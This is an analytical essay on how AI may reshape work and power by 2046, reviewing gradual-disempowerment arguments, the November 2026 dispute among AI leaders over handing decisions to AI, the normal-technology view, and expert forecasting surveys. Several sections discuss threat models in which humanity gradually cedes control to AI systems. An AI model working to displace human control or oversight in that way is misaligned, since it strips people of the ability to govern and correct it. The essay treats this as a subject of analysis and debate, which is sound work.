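Public opinion fits this pattern so far. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community and 77% worried about electricity costs. A higher power bill is easier to notice than a slow loss of influence over the economy.

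People may see the danger and still be unable to stop it. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. This supports Kulveit and colleagues on the force of competition. It also supports Jedlička, because these executives and researchers are asking to change course before the technology they expect has arrived.

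Jedlička's argument makes it look less likely that people will lose power smoothly, though he grants that the process could go on for a long time before unrest broke out. His argument offers little reassurance about disruption, because a violent conflict between supporters and opponents of AI would itself disrupt the institutions in question, perhaps sooner than the gradual process would.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

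In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately hand decisions over to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on November 25, Mills (2026) reported from unnamed sources that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars are safer than human drivers.

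She also cited a February interview with the New York Times, in which Amodei said that people will want to leave decisions to AI when lives or safety are at stake. But he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions than AI would. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

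Anthropic's rivals had already spoken up for human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering a cure for cancer in return for people losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI.

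Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to say he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that people should not give up self-determination even if those advocates were right. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He also objected that the article had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and added that rivals who talk about human control are not building anything different. Castro writes that Axios stood by its report.

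Amodei, Altman and Wang say much the same thing about who should govern. But the gradual-erosion argument is mostly about the automation of tasks, which none of the three proposes to stop. A bank might let AI approve loans, and a ministry might let it draft rules. Each decision could be sensible, and the public might never vote on whether to hand over control.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, comes closest to describing this process in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay in which he speaks only for himself. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even with AI's help. Human involvement would only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happened everywhere, people would lose their leading role in the economy through competition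 alone. Ball believes that much of the industry quietly expects this outcome. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard that they expect it because they think it is inevitable, not good, and urged his listeners to reject it.

### How far it could go by 2046

Kulveit and colleagues give no date themselves, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears nobody will understand finance, politics or science anymore in "five or 10 or 20 years". Both are personal judgments, given without a calculation that others could check.

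The need for human work will probably last longer than Critch's dates suggest. Even if AI took over all 40 million office jobs in the hypothetical economy of 100 million workers by 2035, the other 60 million people would still have work, although their wages might fall as former office workers competed for the same jobs. The government would still need their taxes. For the need for human work to end by 2046, machines would also have to do most of the building, nursing and policing, and companies would have to build every robot for those jobs, whereas they can copy software almost for free.

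That makes absolute disempowerment by 2046 unlikely, unless robots spread nearly as fast as software. Relative disempowerment is easier to imagine, because people can lose much of their bargaining power long before they lose all of it. It could also go far without any visible failure, while elections took place, courts settled disputes and the electricity supply kept working. A lasting shift of the main tax burden away from wages would count as restructuring, but an election that changes little would not count even as strain.

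An early stage of this loss would look like ordinary convenience. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's stock market filing, quoted in The Straits Times. Amodei says it would not be safe to let Claude build new frontier models entirely alone, but he has not said where the limit should be. People can also give Meta's assistant, Muse, access to their email, calendar and bank accounts. The columnist Ezra Klein cites this as an example of gradual loss of control, according to Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати*.

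People can still reverse these decisions. Anyone can cut off an assistant's access to a bank account in a few minutes, and Anthropic's engineers could go back to writing code themselves, though more slowly. People lose influence when taking the work back becomes impractical, perhaps because those who understood it have left or because competitors would pull ahead. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. Governments could also occasionally run a department without AI for a week to check that staff can still do the work.

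## The argument that AI will spread over decades like earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University set out the normal-technology view in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it. The word does not mean minor, since they compare AI to electricity. They present slow change as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

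Narayanan and Kapoor accept the first premise of the argument for rapid disruption, that AI's abilities will keep improving, but reject the premise that firms will adopt AI within years of its becoming good enough. Many readers missed this distinction. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they wrote that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view because of a weak new model, or less sympathetic because of a breakthrough.

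### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Narayanan (2026) illustrated the stages with electricity and programming in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul.

| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in programming | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
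| Invention | Scientists work out the principles of electromagnetism | Language models learn to write code | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | Manufacturers build motors and generators | Companies build coding agents | Products have to work reliably, not just in demonstrations |
| Early adoption | Owners replace the steam engine and change little else | Programmers hand parts of their work to agents | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
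| Adaptation | Owners redesign the whole factory | Perhaps companies write their own software instead of buying it | Organizations, laws and customs change slowly |

Invention matters least to the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. But they think the stages after invention would slow AI's spread even if research became arbitrarily fast.

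AI products take longer to develop when their mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. That loop took over two decades because developers can't let cars crash thousands of times to learn. Offices have a milder version of this problem, since much of a company's knowledge is in its employees' heads and an AI system can't read it.

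Hospitals' experience with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why early adopters are cautious. The tool, sold by the software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

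Habits change slowly even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but according to research cited in *AI as Normal Technology*, that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but people still need time to change how they work, even when a company can make a product available to everyone in a day.

The guide gives a more striking example: almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 switched to thinking automatically, without anyone having to learn anything. This supports the case for faster adoption, because the barrier was partly a badly designed menu and not just users' habits.

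Adaptation is the slowest stage, because many people have to change together. Narayanan said in July 2026 that adaptation takes decades and had not really started, even in programming. It can also stall. Air traffic controllers, for example, still use mid-20th-century technology, although the problems caused by not modernizing have become obvious.

### How factories came to use electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. A typical factory at that time had one big steam engine, which turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power therefore stood near the engine, and owners often built upward to keep the shafts short. Running even one machine meant turning all the shafts.

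When electric motors became available, many factory owners put one where the steam engine had been, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. Most owners waited, partly because a working steam-driven factory was too valuable to tear down. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor and stop one without stopping the rest. Henry Ford's moving assembly line started in 1913. By about 1920 motors supplied roughly half of factory power, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly during the 1920s. Owners also had to hire and train workers differently, give them more autonomy, and learn by trial and error how to control the new processes. The economic historian Paul David, whom Narayanan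 and Kapoor cite, found that electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened.

If AI followed electricity's timetable, counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the large gains would come around 2062. In 2046 AI would be where electricity was in 1906, when most factory machinery still ran on steam or water power. But if AI spread twice as fast as electricity, the gains would come around 2042, within the twenty years considered here. The starting point is also debatable. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would put the gains ten years earlier in both cases. One historical case isn't enough to tell whether AI will spread at the same speed as electricity or twice as fast, so the history of electricity is better evidence against mass unemployment by 2030 than against large changes by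 2046.

Narayanan expects large changes by then. He said in Seoul that "a couple of decades from now, we will have fundamentally reorganized work". But he thinks most adults will still live on wages, so the change he expects would not count as restructuring on the scale used here. As AI takes over tasks, he expects people to move to others, mainly specifying what AI should do and checking that it does so.

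### Why test scores say little about work

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam in 2023, but lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a problem of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work professionals are paid for. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but it is harder to test because a filing has no single right answer.

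Forecasts can have the same problem. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure how much an AI tool helps professionals in realistic conditions.

A single accuracy score also doesn't show whether a system fails predictably. Narayanan's team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes whether a model produces the same result twice and detects its own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

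A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, and its staff need 15 minutes for each, or 250 hours in all. An AI system that gets 70% of the claims right could save most of that time or very little, depending on whether its errors are predictable. If it always fails on the same recognizable kinds of claim, the company can send those 300 to its staff, who need 75 hours to process them, a saving of 175 hours a day. If it fails at random, staff have to check every claim. At 10 minutes per check, that takes 167 hours, and redoing the 300 wrong ones takes another 75, so the company saves only about 8 hours a day.

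Programming is the best place to look for a gap between what AI can do and how useful it is, because coding agents are good and programmers have adopted them quickly. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into three parts. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test the result and take responsibility for it. AI has mainly shortened the second part. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

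Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Narayanan puts coding and debugging at about a third of the work. If AI made that third eight times faster, the whole job would still take 71% as long as before, so output would rise by about 40%.

The title's "and won't" goes further than this evidence. It depends on people continuing to make the decisions and check AI's work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this because poorly supervised AI makes costly mistakes and because societies can use law and custom to keep people accountable. On the gradual-erosion view, competition would weaken these safeguards once AI made fewer mistakes than the people checking it.

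Even Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their reading of the job market. In April 2025 they named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. In July 2026 Narayanan said that the number of translators had stayed more or less stable, and cited them as an example of people who keep their jobs even though AI is very good at their work.

### Attackers do not have to wait

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson found the normal-technology view persuasive on the economy. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI models develop abilities that even their makers don't foresee.

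Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which also ran in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They explained that their argument about jobs, which rests on slow adoption, doesn't apply to misuse, because a criminal gang can use a new model on the day it comes out. They argue separately that the danger from misuse depends on the *offense-defense balance*, whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on *resilience*, society's ability to absorb attacks and recover from them.

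They are fairly hopeful about both, and their main example is software that finds security flaws. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws faster than people can, by feeding other software unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders had more money to spend on such tools and better access to their own systems.

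Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such transitions can cause harm. In the early years of the internet, for example, teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be "at real risk" this time. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests of these systems and to reward people who report flaws. They recommend guarding against biological attacks by watching the later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, since an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as information.

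Thompson would consider stopping companies from selling models that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download soon catch up with the best ones. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked, as far as they have, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent. They also point out that the US government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s but eventually relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

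Their hope for resilience is in tension with their argument about jobs. They expect slow organizations to delay the effects on employment, but a hospital that takes ten years to reorganize its paperwork around AI may also take years to fix its security. By their own account, resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government is bad at all three. So AI could cause long blackouts in the 2030s while changing most jobs only slowly, and the normal-technology view doesn't rule that out. Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI because they think it needs a separate analysis.

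### Whether electricity is the right comparison

To switch to electricity in 1890, a factory owner had to buy motors, run cables and often put up a new building, whereas an office worker can start using AI in a minute. Scott Alexander emphasizes this difference in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that employees are adopting AI without waiting for their institutions. The group is known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Alexander cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

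Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors very differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. Most of the AI use in that survey was for routine tasks, such as typing up dictated notes. The two sides disagree even about what doctors were doing two years ago. But neither side's figure shows that a hospital has reorganized its work or cut its staff, the kind of change that would affect jobs.

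Alexander also thinks average use is the wrong measure, because the boldest adopters will set the pace. He is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. When the US announced new tariffs in 2025, reporters noticed that the formula resembled what popular chatbots suggested. The government denied using AI, but if an official had used it, one conversation could have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the hours people spend with AI. This is a good objection to using hours as a measure of influence. It is a weaker objection to the claim about jobs, because millions of employers would have to act before office workers lost their jobs in large numbers.

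A deeper objection is that AI can do some of the adapting itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but AI can connect software systems, write training manuals and draft new procedures. Alexander also expects advanced AI to help cut red tape. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that electricity may be the wrong comparison because earlier tools supported human thought while AI imitates it. But the blogger concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035.

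Alexander's comparison of AI to a paralegal makes the objection stronger. Factories had to change their layout because they had been built around a steam engine, but offices are built around people, and managers already know how to give work to a junior colleague and check it. If AI becomes enough like a good junior colleague, companies might need to reorganize very little. Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped for a "drop-in replacement" and were disappointed. He may be right about AI, but the history of motors isn't good evidence for it, because nobody expected a motor to take instructions.

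How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends on how much of the delay consists of thinking and writing. Suppose a regulator needs 24 months to approve a new medical use of AI: 6 for drafting and analysis, and 18 for trials, public comment and appeals. If AI did all the drafting and analysis in a day, the process would still take 18 months. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the remaining delays, like those 18 months, don't consist of thinking and writing. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and more computing can't shorten the time patients take to recover.

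Alexander would say that some apparent delays are only signs of weak AI. Teenagers learn to drive within months, so he sees no reason why a machine should always need decades of data. That seems right about driving but is less clear for court appeals, where the delay doesn't come from slow learning.

### If AI learns to improve itself

The critics expect a break with history mainly because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but never improved themselves. In 2025 Alexander and his colleagues expected this process to start within two to ten years. Thompson quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as giving it a 60% chance by 2028.

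Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that an AI system could improve its own design, but he doesn't think this would put everyone out of work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argues that hospitals, courts and customers could keep moving at their usual speed while the system improved. He also thinks self-improvement would work best where a computer can check the results, as with making a model run faster, and less well where quality is a matter of judgment.

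In a footnote to their guide, the authors say that their whole thesis might be mistaken, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In Seoul, Narayanan defended the framework as applying "unless and until" a break of this kind occurs. If they are wrong, the authors think they will probably be wrong about nearly everything, not just a date or two, because their claims depend on one another.

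They have since begun to test how close the loop is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with critical parts of the research. Two papers are a small sample, and the test covers only the agents available by July 2026. The result doesn't contradict Amodei's claim that AI already speeds up AI research, since engineering is a large part of that research. A company could make much faster progress by automating the engineering while people still chose the questions.

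## How much ten- and twenty-year forecasts can tell us

Amodei, Critch and Narayanan disagree about what AI will do, but each gives a rough timeline. No one's twenty-year forecasts about AI have been right often enough to justify much trust in such timelines.

A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a year can check whether it rained on about a fifth of such days. Forecasters who pass this test are *calibrated*. Someone who forecasts twenty years ahead might see two results in a career, and a few results prove little. Of ten events with a 10% chance, one should happen on average, and of ten with a 20% chance, two. It takes around a hundred events to tell those two forecasters apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization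 RAND, found that the field of AGI forecasting has no such record to check. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed and fact-checked them.)

Forecasters also lack comparable cases. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because thousands of similar houses have burned. Someone forecasting AI has only a handful of earlier technologies to choose from, and the forecast depends largely on which one they pick. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, while most American adults had a smartphone within ten years of the first iPhone. If AI comes to do most mental work, neither is a good guide, because no earlier machine could do most mental work.

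### Alarms that came too early

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memo called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers and automatic machines would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor, and that jobs could then no longer be the main way of distributing income. So they asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. US unemployment fell from about 5% at the time to 3.5% by 1969, and today more than twice as many Americans have jobs as in 1964.

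Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was 29 years late. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work that a person can do.

A more recent estimate came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University in 2013. With machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, and thought computers might be able to do these jobs within perhaps a decade or two. They did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, but many people took the paper as a forecast that 47%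 of jobs would disappear.

In 2023, ten years after Frey and Osborne's forecast, US unemployment was below 4%. The second decade runs until 2033, so they could still prove right about what computers can do. But their figure depended heavily on the method. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of whole occupations, and got 9% for the United States.

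This history is a reason to think any new alarm is less likely to be right, but it doesn't show that the next one will be false. Simon overestimated the machines of his time. The 1964 memo underestimated the economy's ability to create other work, though that might be harder if AI could take the new jobs as well. The chess forecast was right about the event but decades wrong about the date, and for a claim about 2036 to 2046, an error that large is almost as bad as being wrong altogether.

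### Two questions, 69 years apart

Forecasts in the largest survey of AI researchers differed by 69 years depending on the question. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others answered the same question about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

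An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think of harder cases.

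Respondents to both questions were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption probably doesn't explain the later date, even though Sarma and colleagues describe that date as including economic deployment.

A smaller change in wording matters just as much for the period considered here. Half the respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. On the question about tasks, the first group put the 50% point 17 years ahead, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years ahead, in 2057. The well-known date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Whether the survey shows machines matching people by 2046 therefore depends on which wording is used.

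### What LEAP's panel expects by 2040

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) addresses part of the objection by surveying the same people every month and including questions whose answers will be known within a few years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which began in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organizations. LEAP also surveys the general public and *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

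In those waves, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The survey had shown respondents an older estimate of 2%, which may have lowered their answers. Across all questions, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's stated uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry gave similar forecasts as groups, so the disagreement is not simply between optimistic insiders and doubtful outsiders.

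LEAP uses the election forecaster Nate Silver's *Technological Richter Scale* to ask about society as a whole. As on the earthquake scale, higher levels are for rarer events. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for a change as large as the rise of humans.

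The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. These add up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by then. Superforecasters gave almost the same odds.

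Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose in the nine months since Wave 1, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. But most of them changed their forecast by one level or less. About 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

The scale measures how much a technology matters, regardless of whether its effects are good or bad. In the same survey wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so a level 8 rating does not settle the argument with them. They would disagree with the panel about the date, because if AI followed electricity's timetable, its large gains would come well after 2040.

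Wave 8 of LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional in the top tenth at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039.

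The year 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If it is counted, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and by 2046 it is about one in three. (These figures treat the medians as one person's forecast, so they are approximate.)

### A mistake in the scenario question

In its first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Readers then noticed that the survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in 2030.

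An expert's estimate of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can differ widely from the chance she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her best estimate of the share is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, more than twice the chance she gives to rapid progress.

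The researchers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. They defended the question by saying that a panel's vote can be scored in 2030, whereas people might argue forever about whether progress was really rapid. That is a fair reason to include the question, but at least one respondent said he had misread it, so nobody can tell from the answers how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

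Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slowest, labeled "slow", AI could handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. One of the researchers replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. Experts who disagree that much about the present can give the same answer about 2030 and mean different things.

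### Economists' forecasts with and without rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used similar scenarios but asked for probabilities. They also asked separately how capable AI will become and what capable AI would do to the economy, two questions that most forecasts combine. Respondents gave one forecast that took everything into account and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

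The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed it. They kept 69 economists and 52 AI experts and added superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the 69 economists "leading", but only two of them came from the study's group of well-known economists. The experts who took part were also younger and less often cited than those invited. But they took the work seriously, spending eight hours on it on average. Adjusting for experience and region hardly changed the main results.

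Economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows the median forecasts for about 2050. The *labor force participation rate*, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% in early 2025, and the economy was growing by about 2.4% a year.

| Group | Annual growth, overall forecast | Annual growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, overall forecast | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
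|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

If AI progress is rapid, economists expect labor force participation to fall by about 7 percentage points. They expect a fall of about 3 points even if progress is slow, mainly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining 4 points, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

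Losing 10 million jobs would hurt, but a participation rate of 55% would not by itself mean that wages had stopped supporting a large share of adults. The annual rate was below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid work. So even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects an outcome closer to "strain" than to "restructuring" on the scale used here.

But the forecasts range widely around the median. The researchers pooled the economists' full forecasts for the rapid scenario and found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. Tens of millions of people would have left the workforce, and the law would almost certainly have to provide another lasting source of income. Multiplying this probability by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives a rough 2% chance of both, which understates the total risk because AI could also progress slowly until 2030 and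 quickly afterwards.

Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that new technologies take decades to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument. The forecasts show that many economists find it convincing but are not separate evidence that it is true.

Karger and colleagues found that economists' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable AI will become. Even if all economists agreed that AI would outperform people at most tasks by 2030, much of the dispute about jobs and growth would remain.

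Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller European survey for *Governing rapid technological change*, and asked experts directly about AI's impact on society over the next two decades. They used a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer several rounds of questions without knowing who else is taking part. They invited 203 experts in spring 2024, and 29 took part, 22 of them in the first round. In that round, eight experts (36%) rated the impact "transformative", the highest of five ratings, and four (18%) rated the risks "extreme". The researchers didn't specify what would count as transformative, so nobody will be able to judge in 2044 whether those answers were right.

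The same experts gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 to the probability that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. This is some evidence that people who work on European AI policy share Korinek's worry about slow institutions. But the experts were mostly academics, policymakers and think tank staff, and only two came from industry.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

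In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI. By 2025 events had settled 38 of them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. AI also did better than most forecasters expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average across these four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcome a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%.

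Four surprises in the same direction are less damning than they look, because they are closer to one mistake than to four. All four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so a forecaster who got that wrong was likely to get all four wrong.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. People may tend to underestimate progress in software and overestimate how fast companies can build and install expensive equipment. If so, forecasts could underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how fast it will spread through hospitals and factories. This is a guess based on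 a few questions, though Amodei did overestimate how quickly businesses would let AI write their code.

LEAP has since had a surprise too. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP (2025) asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics questions, only one of which had an accepted solution at the time. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy and colleagues) and 20% by 2030 (Bazir).

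The event LEAP described happened within about a year. OpenAI set separate groups of AI agents to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison, they solved it on September 5, 2026, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics. It adds that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. LEAP's wording allows for such collaboration.

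An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this result alone doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated. But it came in the first year, which would have had only about a 4% chance if the 20% had been spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030. Together with the Olympiad, this early result suggests that forecasters have been slow to recognize how quickly AI is improving at mathematics.

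Metaculus (2024) asked a stricter question about the same problems, which was when an AI system would solve one "operating independently" and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The seventeen people who had answered gave a median date of December 2035. A result could settle LEAP's question without settling this one.

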